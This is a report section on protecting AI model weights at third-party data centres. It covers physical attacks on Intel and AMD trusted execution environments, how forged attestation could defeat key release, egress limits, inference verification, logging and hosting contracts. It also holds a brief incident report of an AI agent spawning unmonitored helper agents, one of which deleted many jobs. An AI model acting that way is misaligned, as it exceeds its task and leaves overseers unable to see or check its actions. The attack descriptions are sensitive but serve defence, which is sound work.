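AMD's newer processors can also hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which addresses ciphertext side channels such as HyperTheft's. The owner should require this feature wherever the processor supports it, although it protects only against software attacks. According to Shen and Qin, the TEE.fail attack bypassed it by physically probing the memory connection.

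## Attacks on trusted execution environments through physical access

Anyone who can open a server can attach equipment to the connections between its chips, where software protections do not apply. Since 2024, researchers have used cheap versions of such equipment to defeat the trusted execution environments in Intel's and AMD's server processors. When a model owner rents servers, employees of the host, its landlord or a repair firm can open them most easily, usually without the model owner present.

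### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Chip makers designed these TEEs to resist hostile software on a machine in a guarded building. Google's review of Intel TDX lists only software among the threats the design should withstand, such as a malicious hypervisor, operating system, start-up firmware or neighbouring virtual machine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from their threat models, according to Wombatech (2025).

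Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is defensible for a chip vendor, which has no say in who guards its chips. But as Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail*, server TEEs rely on the data centre operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting that operator. A model owner does the same when it uses a TEE to protect its weights from the cloud provider hosting them.

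The exclusion also weakens attestation. A verifier can refuse outdated firmware, but a chip maker has no duty to release a fix for an attack outside its threat model. According to Particle News, Intel did not plan to issue a CVE (the standard public identifier for a security flaw) for WireTap, one of the attacks described below. An owner can therefore require every published fix and still accept machines that are open to physical attack.

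### From BadRAM to DDRop

BadRAM, disclosed in late 2024, broke the protections of AMD's SEV-SNP with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. It interfered with how memory addresses map to physical locations. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work.

In September 2025 the same team and the University of Birmingham bypassed those fixes with an attack called Battering RAM. Their device is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, and it cost less than 50 euros. Shen and Qin note that it evades the fixes' check for tampering when the machine starts. The device let the researchers extract sensitive information from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the chip makers considered the attack out of scope. AMD states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory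 Aliasing*, a bulletin on this kind of attack, that it plans no mitigations.

WireTap, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published on the same day, only observed memory traffic. It extracted a signing key from Intel's SGX in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers could then use the key to forge attestation reports. In one test, they used a forged report to join a blockchain network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

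Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, not on newer servers with DDR5. Four weeks later, on 28 October 2025, Chuang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on WireTap, disclosed TEE.fail, which works on DDR5. They estimated that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The Ritual engineer puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack that also requires control of the server's operating system.

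TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the highest status, "UpToDate". On AMD's Zen 5, it extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine despite the feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The code using these keys was written to avoid timing leaks, a precaution that helps against software attacks but did not stop this physical one.

DDRop followed in September 2026. Earlier devices for DDR5 could only observe, but this one can make the processor keep using old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the parts at $159 per device when building ten, excluding labour and research. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do the rest through software, given control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware. On Intel TDX, the researchers achieved two results that matter for weights:

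- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and afterwards the victim's attestation status looked normal.
- They gave a malicious virtual machine of their own the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from it.

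| Attack and disclosure | Target | Equipment cost | Access | What it gained | Chip makers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Memory modules | Access to data in protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Motherboard | Sensitive data; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Out of scope |
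| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Server, for under 45 minutes | Attestation signing key | Out of scope; no CVE planned |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Server, for 3 to 15 minutes, and its operating system | Intel attestation key; other keys on Intel and AMD | Out of scope |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, then control of the host's software | On TDX, readable memory and forged measurements | Researchers told Intel and AMD in advance |

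In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as platforms the research covers, and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations either.

AMD has been more helpful when firmware could solve the problem. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different physical attack, which could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD calls the attack out of scope but supplied fixes in firmware dated December 2025. A model owner should therefore still ask a host to install any available fixes for physical attacks.

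None of these published demonstrations involved stealing model weights. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* also reported no evidence that TEE.fail had been used in real attacks. The low prices don't reflect the skill the research required, but later attackers need less skill because the DDRop team is publishing its designs and code.

### Deterministic encryption and old data

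The four attacks since September 2025 exploit limits in the memory encryption of server processors. The encryption is deterministic on both Intel and AMD processors, so a repeated value produces the same encrypted block. An attacker watching the memory connection can therefore use ciphertext side channels, as HyperTheft did through software.

The processor also cannot check whether a block is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, where an old entry still looks valid if someone blocks a new one. A replay attack exploits this by making the processor accept old data as current.

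Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted both kinds of attack because it encrypted the same data differently on every write and protected against replay. But it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. When Intel moved the technology to servers, it gave up these protections to support a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues.

The protections are hard to keep at that size. To detect old data, for example, a processor has to track how many times each block has changed. With an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block, one terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters. That is far more than fits inside a processor, so most of the counters would have to go into the same exposed memory. The processor would then have to verify them as well, which would add work to every read and write.

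Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about 3,000 times the old capacity limit. A protected virtual machine that handles a model this large needs the newer design, and the owner accepts that design's weaknesses.

### What a stolen attestation key does to key release

The most serious result for a model owner is the theft of an attestation key, because the thief can use it to vouch for another machine that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues signed attestation reports this way for software running outside any TEE. The Ritual engineer says one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

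A thief can buy a server of the right type and take as long as necessary to extract its attestation key in private, without entering the host's building. The table traces a forged report through the checks that a key management system makes before releasing the key to the weights.

| Check | Result with a forged report |
|---|---|
| Intel's signature and certificates | Passes until Intel revokes the certificate |
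| Fresh random number from the verifier | Passes, because the thief signs a new report |
| Approved software measurements | Passes, because the thief chooses what the report contains |
| Current firmware | Passes if the key came from an up-to-date machine |
| NVIDIA's report on the GPU | Can pass with a genuine report from another computer |
| List of the host's known processors | Fails, unless the key came from a processor on the list |

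If the thief's false attestation evidence passes every check, the key management service (KMS) encrypts the data key so that only the thief can open it. This can happen even when the connection's encryption works as designed. With the data key and a copy of the encrypted weights, the thief can then decrypt the model on any computer. It makes little difference whether the KMS belongs to the host or the model owner, since either would be relying on the same false evidence.

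NVIDIA's accelerators do not solve this problem. Chuang and colleagues ran a language-model application without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They did this without extracting a key from a GPU. Software in the processor's TEE links the GPU's report to the processor's report, so the link provides no assurance once the processor's report is false.

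The published results are worse for Intel's attestation than for AMD's. SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*), which the equipment observes. On AMD, TEE.fail extracted an application's keys rather than attestation keys. AMD's attestation is not safe from theft in general, though, because BadFuse extracted the underlying secret from Zen 3 using software alone.

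Protecting the attestation key would not be enough either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all share one master key inside their TEEs. Without attacking the attestation system, they extracted one participant's private key and used it to obtain the network's master key. An owner that lets every machine obtain the same data key has a similar exposure, because all the copies are only as secure as the weakest machine.

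A KMS should therefore never release a key on attestation alone. It can also require a credential that the owner gives to each machine it starts, accept requests only from the host's network, and refuse to release a key to the same machine twice. A thief can get around each of these conditions, but needs more than a stolen attestation key to do so.

### Whether confidential computing protects against the host

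Confidential computing still gives substantial protection against attackers who never touch the machine. Someone who breaks into the host's network from abroad can't attach a circuit board to a server, and neither can most of the host's own administrators, who work remotely. The attacks in this section therefore don't help them, provided that the owner accepts attestation reports only from processors it knows are in the host's buildings.

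TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the server's software as well as access to its hardware, and many insiders with physical access lack that control. In the invented inventory entry for neocloud D, nine people administered the network and 30 technicians could touch the machines. If no one has both roles, a theft needs at least two people, and one of them might report the other. A small host may have the same employee do both jobs, so the owner should ask whether it does.

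The Ritual engineer makes a similar point about large clouds. A thief would have to bring equipment past guards and biometric locks, install it on a live system, and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. Dionna Glaze, who worked on the security of Google's virtual firmware before moving to Apple in 2025, argues that no cloud company would destroy its customers' trust this way when one whistleblower could ruin the business. She thinks the technology's real purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is the wrong goal.

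But that argument is about a host's motive and does not show that an attack by the host would fail. A host's management can order an administrator and a technician to work together, and the cost would be trivial next to the value of a frontier model. Chuang and colleagues advise users of TEEs to make sure that they trust their cloud, which concedes that a TEE alone may not stop a malicious host. For servers that rely on TDX or SEV-SNP, these results also strengthen Habryka's claim that a competent team with physical access could extract the weights, which is the step in his argument that his critics challenged most directly.

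The attacks target the main processor's memory modules, but most of a running model's weights are in the accelerators' own memory, which is harder to tap. Reading a virtual machine's memory could still expose the data key, which would unlock every copy of the weights encrypted with it. Choosing a cloud with a different design does not avoid the problem. The Ritual engineer writes that Amazon's Nitro does not help against an Amazon insider with physical access.

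Governments can also put pressure on a host. The Ritual engineer cites more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which the essay defines as US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell anyone. Demands for records do not show that the US government can order a cloud company to tamper with a server. The engineer also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that a government could obtain attestation keys from the chip maker. This has some basis, since Sakurai writes that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it.

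Today's confidential computing does not prevent a host's executives from stealing model weights, but it makes theft slower, riskier and more likely to involve witnesses. A model owner should not rely on the hardware to protect its weights from a dishonest host. If the owner has good reason to trust the executives and is worried about hackers or a single dishonest employee, confidential computing is well worth the small slowdown.

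### Guarding and inspecting the machines

The hardware can't withstand an attacker who opens it, so the data centre operator has to keep attackers out of the building. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access, constant surveillance and six layers of physical control, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's are comparable. Hosts that lease space in someone else's building may have less control over who comes in.

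A guard at the door does not help against a technician with a legitimate reason to be there. An ordinary repair, such as replacing a memory module, gives the technician more than a few minutes with the hardware, so an escort has to know what the technician is installing. The host can record the serial number of each part, photograph the inside of the server before closing it, and put numbered seals on the case. Ideally, the camera recordings and seal numbers go directly to the model owner as well as to the host.

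Removing the weights before a repair is sensible but not sufficient, because a device like DDRop's can be left in the machine and used to attack it after the weights come back. The owner should require an inspection before the machine returns to service, and should withhold the key after an unexplained shutdown or if the case has been opened. New servers need inspection too, since De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant a device during delivery or installation.

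Software can detect some tampering, though less than before. The earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow down the memory, which a monitoring program might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. Sensors that report an opened case are more promising because they do not depend on how the attacker's device works. However, someone has to respond to the alarm, and the host usually operates the sensors.

### Revoking keys and listing known machines

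If a machine's attestation key leaks, the chip maker can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject every report signed with that key. But someone has to discover the theft first, and KU Leuven says Battering RAM can leave no trace. Sakurai adds that reporting the problem and waiting for the chip maker to act may take time, so a host should be able to withdraw its own approval of a machine at once.

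According to the Ritual engineer, a factory reset of Intel SGX generates a new platform identifier, so reports signed under the old identity no longer match the current list. An owner could ask its host to reset a machine whenever it arrives, changes hands or has an unexplained repair. The reset does not fix the memory encryption, so a thief who regains access can steal the new key.

Accepting only machines on a list of known ones is the best available defence against a thief with a private server. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in secure locations, and the blockchain networks affected by WireTap and TEE.fail largely did something like this. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already had some control beyond attestation or added one.

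A model owner with several clouds would need lists that work across different chips. AMD lets a registered cloud company use a signing key that identifies it, but only for SEV-SNP. Intel's ownership endorsements, which Bronk and colleagues describe, cover only SGX and TDX. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors in a single format. On Intel's TDX the extra check took about five milliseconds. (No Arm server with the relevant TEE was available, so Sakurai tested that part in an emulator.)

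An attacker who forges reports with a stolen key cannot change which chip the key belongs to, because the chip maker's certificate ties the two together. A key from a private server would therefore fail a check against the owner's list of approved chips. The owner should also record which GPUs belong to each machine and reject any that appear with the wrong processor, which would make it harder to use a report borrowed from another machine's GPU.

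Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the machines inside the host's buildings and leaves that risk to the host. For an owner defending against the host itself, the list narrows the search after a theft but does not prevent one.

### Changes to the chips

A complete remedy would need different memory encryption, which Sakurai says requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the encryption in existing processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

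TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode makes some tampering with memory detectable. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim into debug mode only under the weaker default setting, so an owner should ask its hosts to turn the stronger mode on. That mode did not stop the researchers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, so the owner still needs the list of known machines and the other conditions for releasing a key.

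AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips on 12 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The announcement shows that a large chip maker is willing to sell protection against physical attack, but it does not cover the EPYC processors or Instinct GPUs that run large models in data centres.

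A longer-term project, the Trustless TEE Initiative, aims to build open hardware whose keys come from tiny physical variations in each chip and are hard to extract by probing. The Ritual engineer describes its signing chip alone as a four-year programme. Model owners that order servers in the meantime should ask the chip maker in writing whether the memory encryption still produces repeated blocks and accepts old data, because a newer model may still have either weakness.

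## Limiting what can leave and detecting theft

Isolation, attestation and key control can each fail, but a model owner can still try to make a theft slow enough to notice. A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, and a thief has to move them somewhere else. An egress limit can slow this by capping how much data can leave a network in a given time.

### How long a copy takes to leave

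Dividing the size of the weights by the outbound limit gives the shortest possible time for a theft over the network.

| Outbound limit | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody recognises the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

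The owner still has to notice a theft in time, because at one megabyte a second a thief can copy about a quarter of a one-terabyte model in three days and all of it within two weeks. A two-week delay in detection is realistic, judging by an incident described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key to its models' interface and had access to Claude Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. They did not reach any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

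An egress limit can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It can't protect small secrets either, since a 32-byte data key would fit under any limit that still lets the model answer questions.

### What Anthropic has published about its limits

Anthropic introduced egress limits with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. According to its announcement, security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other new controls. To set them up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks. It expected to keep lowering the limits until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed.

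In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls. It no longer called them preliminary, but claimed only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic listed egress limits again in its August report. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

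None of these accounts gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It is also unclear whether the limits apply at every host. Third-party partners must have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's under the May 2025 report, but the report's nine examples of these controls don't include egress limits.

### The hardware limit in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit. Their draft puts every system that handles the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building, and caps the rate at which data can leave it. The cap should hold even if nobody detects the attempt. Each organisation sets its own cap based on the size of its model and how long a theft should take. For a one-terabyte model and a target of one year, the cap would be about 32 kilobytes a second.

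The draft suggests several ways to work within such a low cap. An organisation can keep data-heavy work inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or send out only summarised results. A powerful model inside can also write a plan for weaker models outside to carry out. Larger amounts of data have to be moved on encrypted drives. That would include the weights, so a company that trained a model in one enclave would have to send it to the next by courier.

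All of this assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. If they are not, the draft says that other controls are necessary. The assumption fits the draft's main use case, a company whose models do AI research internally. If such a model sends out a billion tokens a day at four bytes each, its output is four gigabytes a day, and a terabyte of weights would take 250 days to leave at that rate.

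### When a public service sends out more than the model

The assumption fails for a large public service. One trillion tokens a day at four bytes each is four terabytes, or four times the size of the example model. A limit high enough to let the answers out would also let out a full copy of the weights every six hours. The draft does not address this problem because its network has no publicly accessible parts.

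Dividing the service among many sites helps against an intruder who has reached only one. With 50 equal sites, each sends out 80 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte takes 12.5 days to leave one site. But an intruder who controls the owner's deployment tool may be able to reach all 50, so the owner also has to consider the total leaving all sites.

Compression allows a lower limit because ordinary text compresses very well and weights generally do not. Suppose it reduced each token from four bytes to half a byte (an invented figure). The trillion tokens would take up half a terabyte, and copying out the weights would take two days instead of six hours. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going further, with stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would only answer short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full text for the user. That would protect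 the best model well, but customers would get most of their text from a weaker one.

Another approach, described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), is to check that what leaves really is the model's output. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate server that knows the seed can process the same prompt and estimate how likely the model was to produce the answer it gave. An unlikely answer may indicate theft or a software bug. This server runs on its own isolated hardware, so it does not slow the main service.

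In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, this left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity available for stolen data, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. For a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one, according to the paper's calculations. If the same 200-fold improvement held for the service that sends out four terabytes a day, a theft would take 50 days instead of six hours.

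False alarms add up when a service produces this much text. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this with a test that accumulates evidence across responses. The owner can check the result after every response, and the chance of ever having a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. According to the paper, verification can reduce how much of the weights can leak through responses but can't prevent leaks entirely, because any inference server has to send responses.

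Anthropic built a similar prototype to detect whether an attacker had secretly altered its models, according to the company's *Previous goals* (2026). The prototype runs on the live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one very rare and harmless fault. The company has not said that it uses the prototype to limit theft.

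A verifier that repeats the model's calculations needs its own copy of the weights, so the owner has to add that copy to the inventory. The verifier also has to run somewhere the host can't alter its results.

### Who controls the equipment that enforces the limit

On rented machines, the host usually runs the switches and firewalls that would enforce an egress limit. Such a limit restricts outside hackers and the model owner's staff, but the host's administrators can change it.

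| Where the limit is | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The host's switches or firewalls | Outsiders and the model owner's staff | Trust in the host |
| The approved software inside the TEE | Also the host's administrators, who can't change that software without failing attestation | A TEE and software that both withstand attack |
| The owner's device in a locked cage around its machines | Also the host's staff, as long as they can't enter the cage | Whole machines for one customer, control of every outgoing cable, the owner's own guards or seals, regular inspections |
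| A building that the owner controls | Everyone except the people who can change the limit | The owner's own network staff and guards, and approval by two people for any change |

A limit inside the TEE adds little because it fails when the isolation it is supposed to back up fails. With the cage or the separate building, the limit still works after an intruder has taken over the servers. Both cost more and need a host that will give up control of part of its site. Neither is available for a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, where the host runs the model in its own accounts.

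Anthropic may be moving towards sites where it could enforce its own limits on what leaves. In October 2026, it added goals for the security of its computing platforms and the physical security of data centres, because it is building more data centres and using more bare-metal servers (Anthropic, 2026). Where a partner manages the building, Anthropic and the partner would still have to specify in the contract who may touch the network equipment.

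### Logs, alerts and approval by two people

An owner can't tell whether it has lost anything unless its monitoring covers the right systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a summary of the August risk report, describes two monitoring failures, neither of which involved stolen weights. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no record to check. In the other, a setting that switched off safety filters for some suppliers' traffic also switched off the log of what the filters would have caught, and nobody noticed for eleven months.

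At a rented site, the host keeps the records of what its own staff do, and could alter them. The owner should therefore receive each entry as it happens and store it where the host can't edit it. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, any later change will be visible. This does not prove that the host recorded everything, so the owner also needs records from other sources to compare:

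- key releases, from the owner's key management system
- restarts and lost connections, from the owner's software
- repair tickets and the serial numbers of replaced parts, from the host or its repair firm
- entries to the building, from whoever runs the doors

If a server disappears from the network for 40 minutes with no repair ticket, the owner should ask why before giving it a key again.

A site's outgoing traffic should also match the work it did. A site that produced 20 billion tokens in a day should have sent out roughly 80 gigabytes, plus some overhead. If the network records show 300 gigabytes, the owner needs to find out what the rest was. Thiergart and colleagues call for this kind of accounting in addition to the hardware cap. The US government control they base their limit on also requires regular tests. An owner could run one by sending out a large harmless file and seeing how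 quickly anyone reacts. Anthropic also uses decoys. A fake weights file makes a good alarm because no legitimate program needs to open it.

Requiring two people to approve access makes unusual access easier to spot because there is less ordinary access to review. Anthropic says an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also required privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, rejected sensitive operations from outside approved networks even with valid credentials, and blocked copying of weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. These rules apply to Anthropic's staff, and a host needs equivalent rules for its own staff.

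### What hosting contracts should require

Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Its May 2025 report is a public example of what a model owner demands from such providers. The requirements include audit logging, penetration testing, protections against insiders, code review by several people, and approval of access to deployed models. The report does not include the contract clauses behind these requirements, whether Anthropic may inspect a partner's site, or how soon a partner must report a break-in. Jason Clinton declined to discuss particular partnerships during the dispute of November 2025.

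A useful contract would give the owner the right to inspect at short notice with its own auditors, and to see the host's original logs as well as its summaries. The same terms have to bind the landlord and the repair firm. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements passed down the host's whole supply chain.

The host should have to report a suspected intrusion within about a day, even if it hasn't confirmed it. New York will soon give developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents, and a developer can't report an intrusion its host hasn't disclosed. Prompt reporting by the host would matter more if lawmakers adopted Anthropic's proposed definition of a critical incident, which covers theft of the weights and deliberate, malicious changes to them.

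### Drives and failed hardware

Storage drives keep their contents when the power is off. The encrypted weights on a drive are safe as long as the key is, but the drive may also hold data that was accidentally saved unencrypted, such as a crash file. Software may be unable to erase a failed drive, though a specialist might still recover data from it.

The safest rule is that no drive leaves the site intact. A representative of the owner, or a witness the owner trusts, should watch each drive being destroyed and check its serial number against the inventory. The contract has to allow for this, because manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty and a lender may have the right to repossess a whole server. Anthropic lists secure destruction of media among its ASL-3 measures but does not describe how this works at its hosts.

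Memory on accelerators and servers normally loses its contents without power, so a failed accelerator is less of a risk than a failed drive. The owner should still confirm that the accelerator has no permanent storage that could hold weights or keys.

### After a confirmed theft

The owner needs a written plan that names who can take a site offline without waiting for a meeting. In the public version of its February 2026 report, Anthropic mentions controls for containing and repairing incidents but does not describe what it would do after losing weights. A plan could follow this order:

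1. Block outgoing traffic from the affected site and stop releasing keys to it. If the transfer is still under way, this may leave the thief with an incomplete copy.
2. Save logs, memory images and camera recordings before anyone restarts or wipes a machine. Some of this evidence will belong to the host, so the contract must oblige the host to keep it.
3. Establish which model left, how much of it, and whether it was encrypted. If the thief has only the encrypted file, destroy every key that opens it.
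4. Check the other hosts, starting with those that share the same deployment tool, administrator accounts or repair firm.
5. Tell the police, regulators and the other hosts. If the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, the government agencies that defend against those threats need to know what it can do.
6. Watch for the model online and ask websites to remove any copies.

Early warning matters most if the thief has a complete, usable copy, because the theft cuts into the four to seven months that AISI estimated defenders have to prepare. An owner that keeps quiet for several weeks to protect its reputation would use up more of that time. The plan should therefore specify who will be told and how soon, and the owner should rehearse it with each host, including at night.

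## Comparing hosts with the requirements of the higher security levels

A model owner can check a host against RAND's lists of measures for SL3, SL4 and SL5 before sending it any weights. RAND meant the lists as rough benchmarks rather than a compliance test, so a host may reach the same goal by other means. But several measures conflict with common hosting arrangements, and companies publish too little for outsiders to check many of the others.

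### What each level asks of a rented site

At SL3, RAND wants weights stored in a cloud to be on a network reserved for sensitive data. For example, it says that Amazon's GovCloud, a separate cloud for US government work, qualifies but standard AWS does not. The machines can't be shared with other organisations. Guards must work for the model owner or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, which is a problem at neoclouds whose landlords run the building. RAND also suggests hourly checks for intruders, monthly searches for hidden devices, and installing critical updates, including firmware, on production systems within seven days.

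SL3 also forbids giving any third-party service access to the weights. Read literally, this excludes Amazon Bedrock, where an Amazon team runs Claude in Amazon's own accounts. RAND can't have meant to forbid all outside hosting, because it also covers on-premises deployment. However, RAND does not explain how an owner could follow the rule in an on-premises deployment at SL3 or SL4.

SL4 is harder to meet in a shared data centre. The owner's hardware needs at least a room of its own, which one person, or even two together, should not be able to enter without further approval. All outgoing data must pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not provide this isolation, though "a more boutique service" might.

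RAND's SL4 list also includes a hardware limit on outgoing data. It suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. The example service, which sends out four terabytes a day, would use up a year's allowance in 18 minutes. If 50 equal sites shared the work and each had its own allowance, they would all reach the limit in 15 hours. A large public service therefore can't meet SL4 as the list stands. RAND said the threshold needed more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits could work without severe harm to legitimate use.

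For SL5, RAND expected every model in production to run inside a sealed module, similar to the hardware security modules that hold encryption keys. The module would accept requests and return answers but could never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It wanted the casing to meet "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so it is unclear how strong the casing should be. Copies outside such modules would have to stay on a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes leaving per month by any route.

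### Public evidence on four kinds of site

The table rates ten of these requirements, including two from a draft SL5 standard described below. "Shown" means outsiders have confirmed the measure, and "claimed" means a company or someone familiar with its sites says it exists. "Absent" means there is evidence that the measure is missing, and "undisclosed" means the companies have not given enough detail to tell. A dash marks an unrated combination.

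| Requirement | Owner's own site | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: approval and logging of access to weights | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | – |
| SL3: no third-party service has access | – | Absent for managed services | – | – |
| SL3: guards and several physical barriers | Claimed by Google | Claimed | – | – |
| SL3: critical updates within a week | – | – | Absent at some providers | – |
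| SL4: hardware limit on outgoing data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – |
| SL4: confidential computing | Claimed for one Google service | Claimed for some chips | Claimed by some providers | Claimed |
| SL4: TEE that resists physical attack | Absent on Intel and AMD processors | Absent on Intel and AMD processors | Absent on Intel and AMD processors | Absent on Intel and AMD processors |
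| SL5: isolated network or sealed module | Prototype network claimed | Absent for public services | Absent for public services | – |
| Draft SL5: encrypted links between accelerators | Claimed for newer NVIDIA chips | Claimed for newer NVIDIA chips; undisclosed for TPUs and Trainium | Claimed for newer NVIDIA chips | Claimed for newer NVIDIA chips |
| Draft SL5: tamper-protected accelerators | Absent on NVIDIA chips | Absent on NVIDIA chips; undisclosed for TPUs and Trainium | Absent on NVIDIA chips | Absent on NVIDIA chips |

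None of the ratings is "shown", and the best outside evidence suggests that hosts fall short of the requirements. At some neoclouds, SemiAnalysis's testers found flaws that had been public for more than three years, and academic researchers broke the processors' TEEs with cheap equipment.

The claims also differ in strength. Anthropic says it requires partners to control and log access, but it has not published the contracts or any audit of whether partners comply. Several neoclouds support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but a particular lab may not have switched it on. Anthropic's prototype of an isolated environment is meant to measure how much isolation slows the company's work, and it does not serve customers.

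Changing hosts makes little difference to the requirements that depend on chips, since an NVIDIA accelerator has the same protection in any building. It matters more for guards, updates and access, which are also the measures an owner can inspect or write into a contract.

A host's security certificates do not fill the gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that the standards still work for ordinary data centres but were not designed for frontier training. For example, they focus on traffic entering and leaving a site, while most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. They also give too little attention to checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy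 of the model. The study covers sites with a single owner and user. According to the study, other ownership models and uses such as inference will probably complicate the problem further.

### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026, and there appears to be no later version. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and the security chief of Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's hosts, but those people may not endorse the whole draft.

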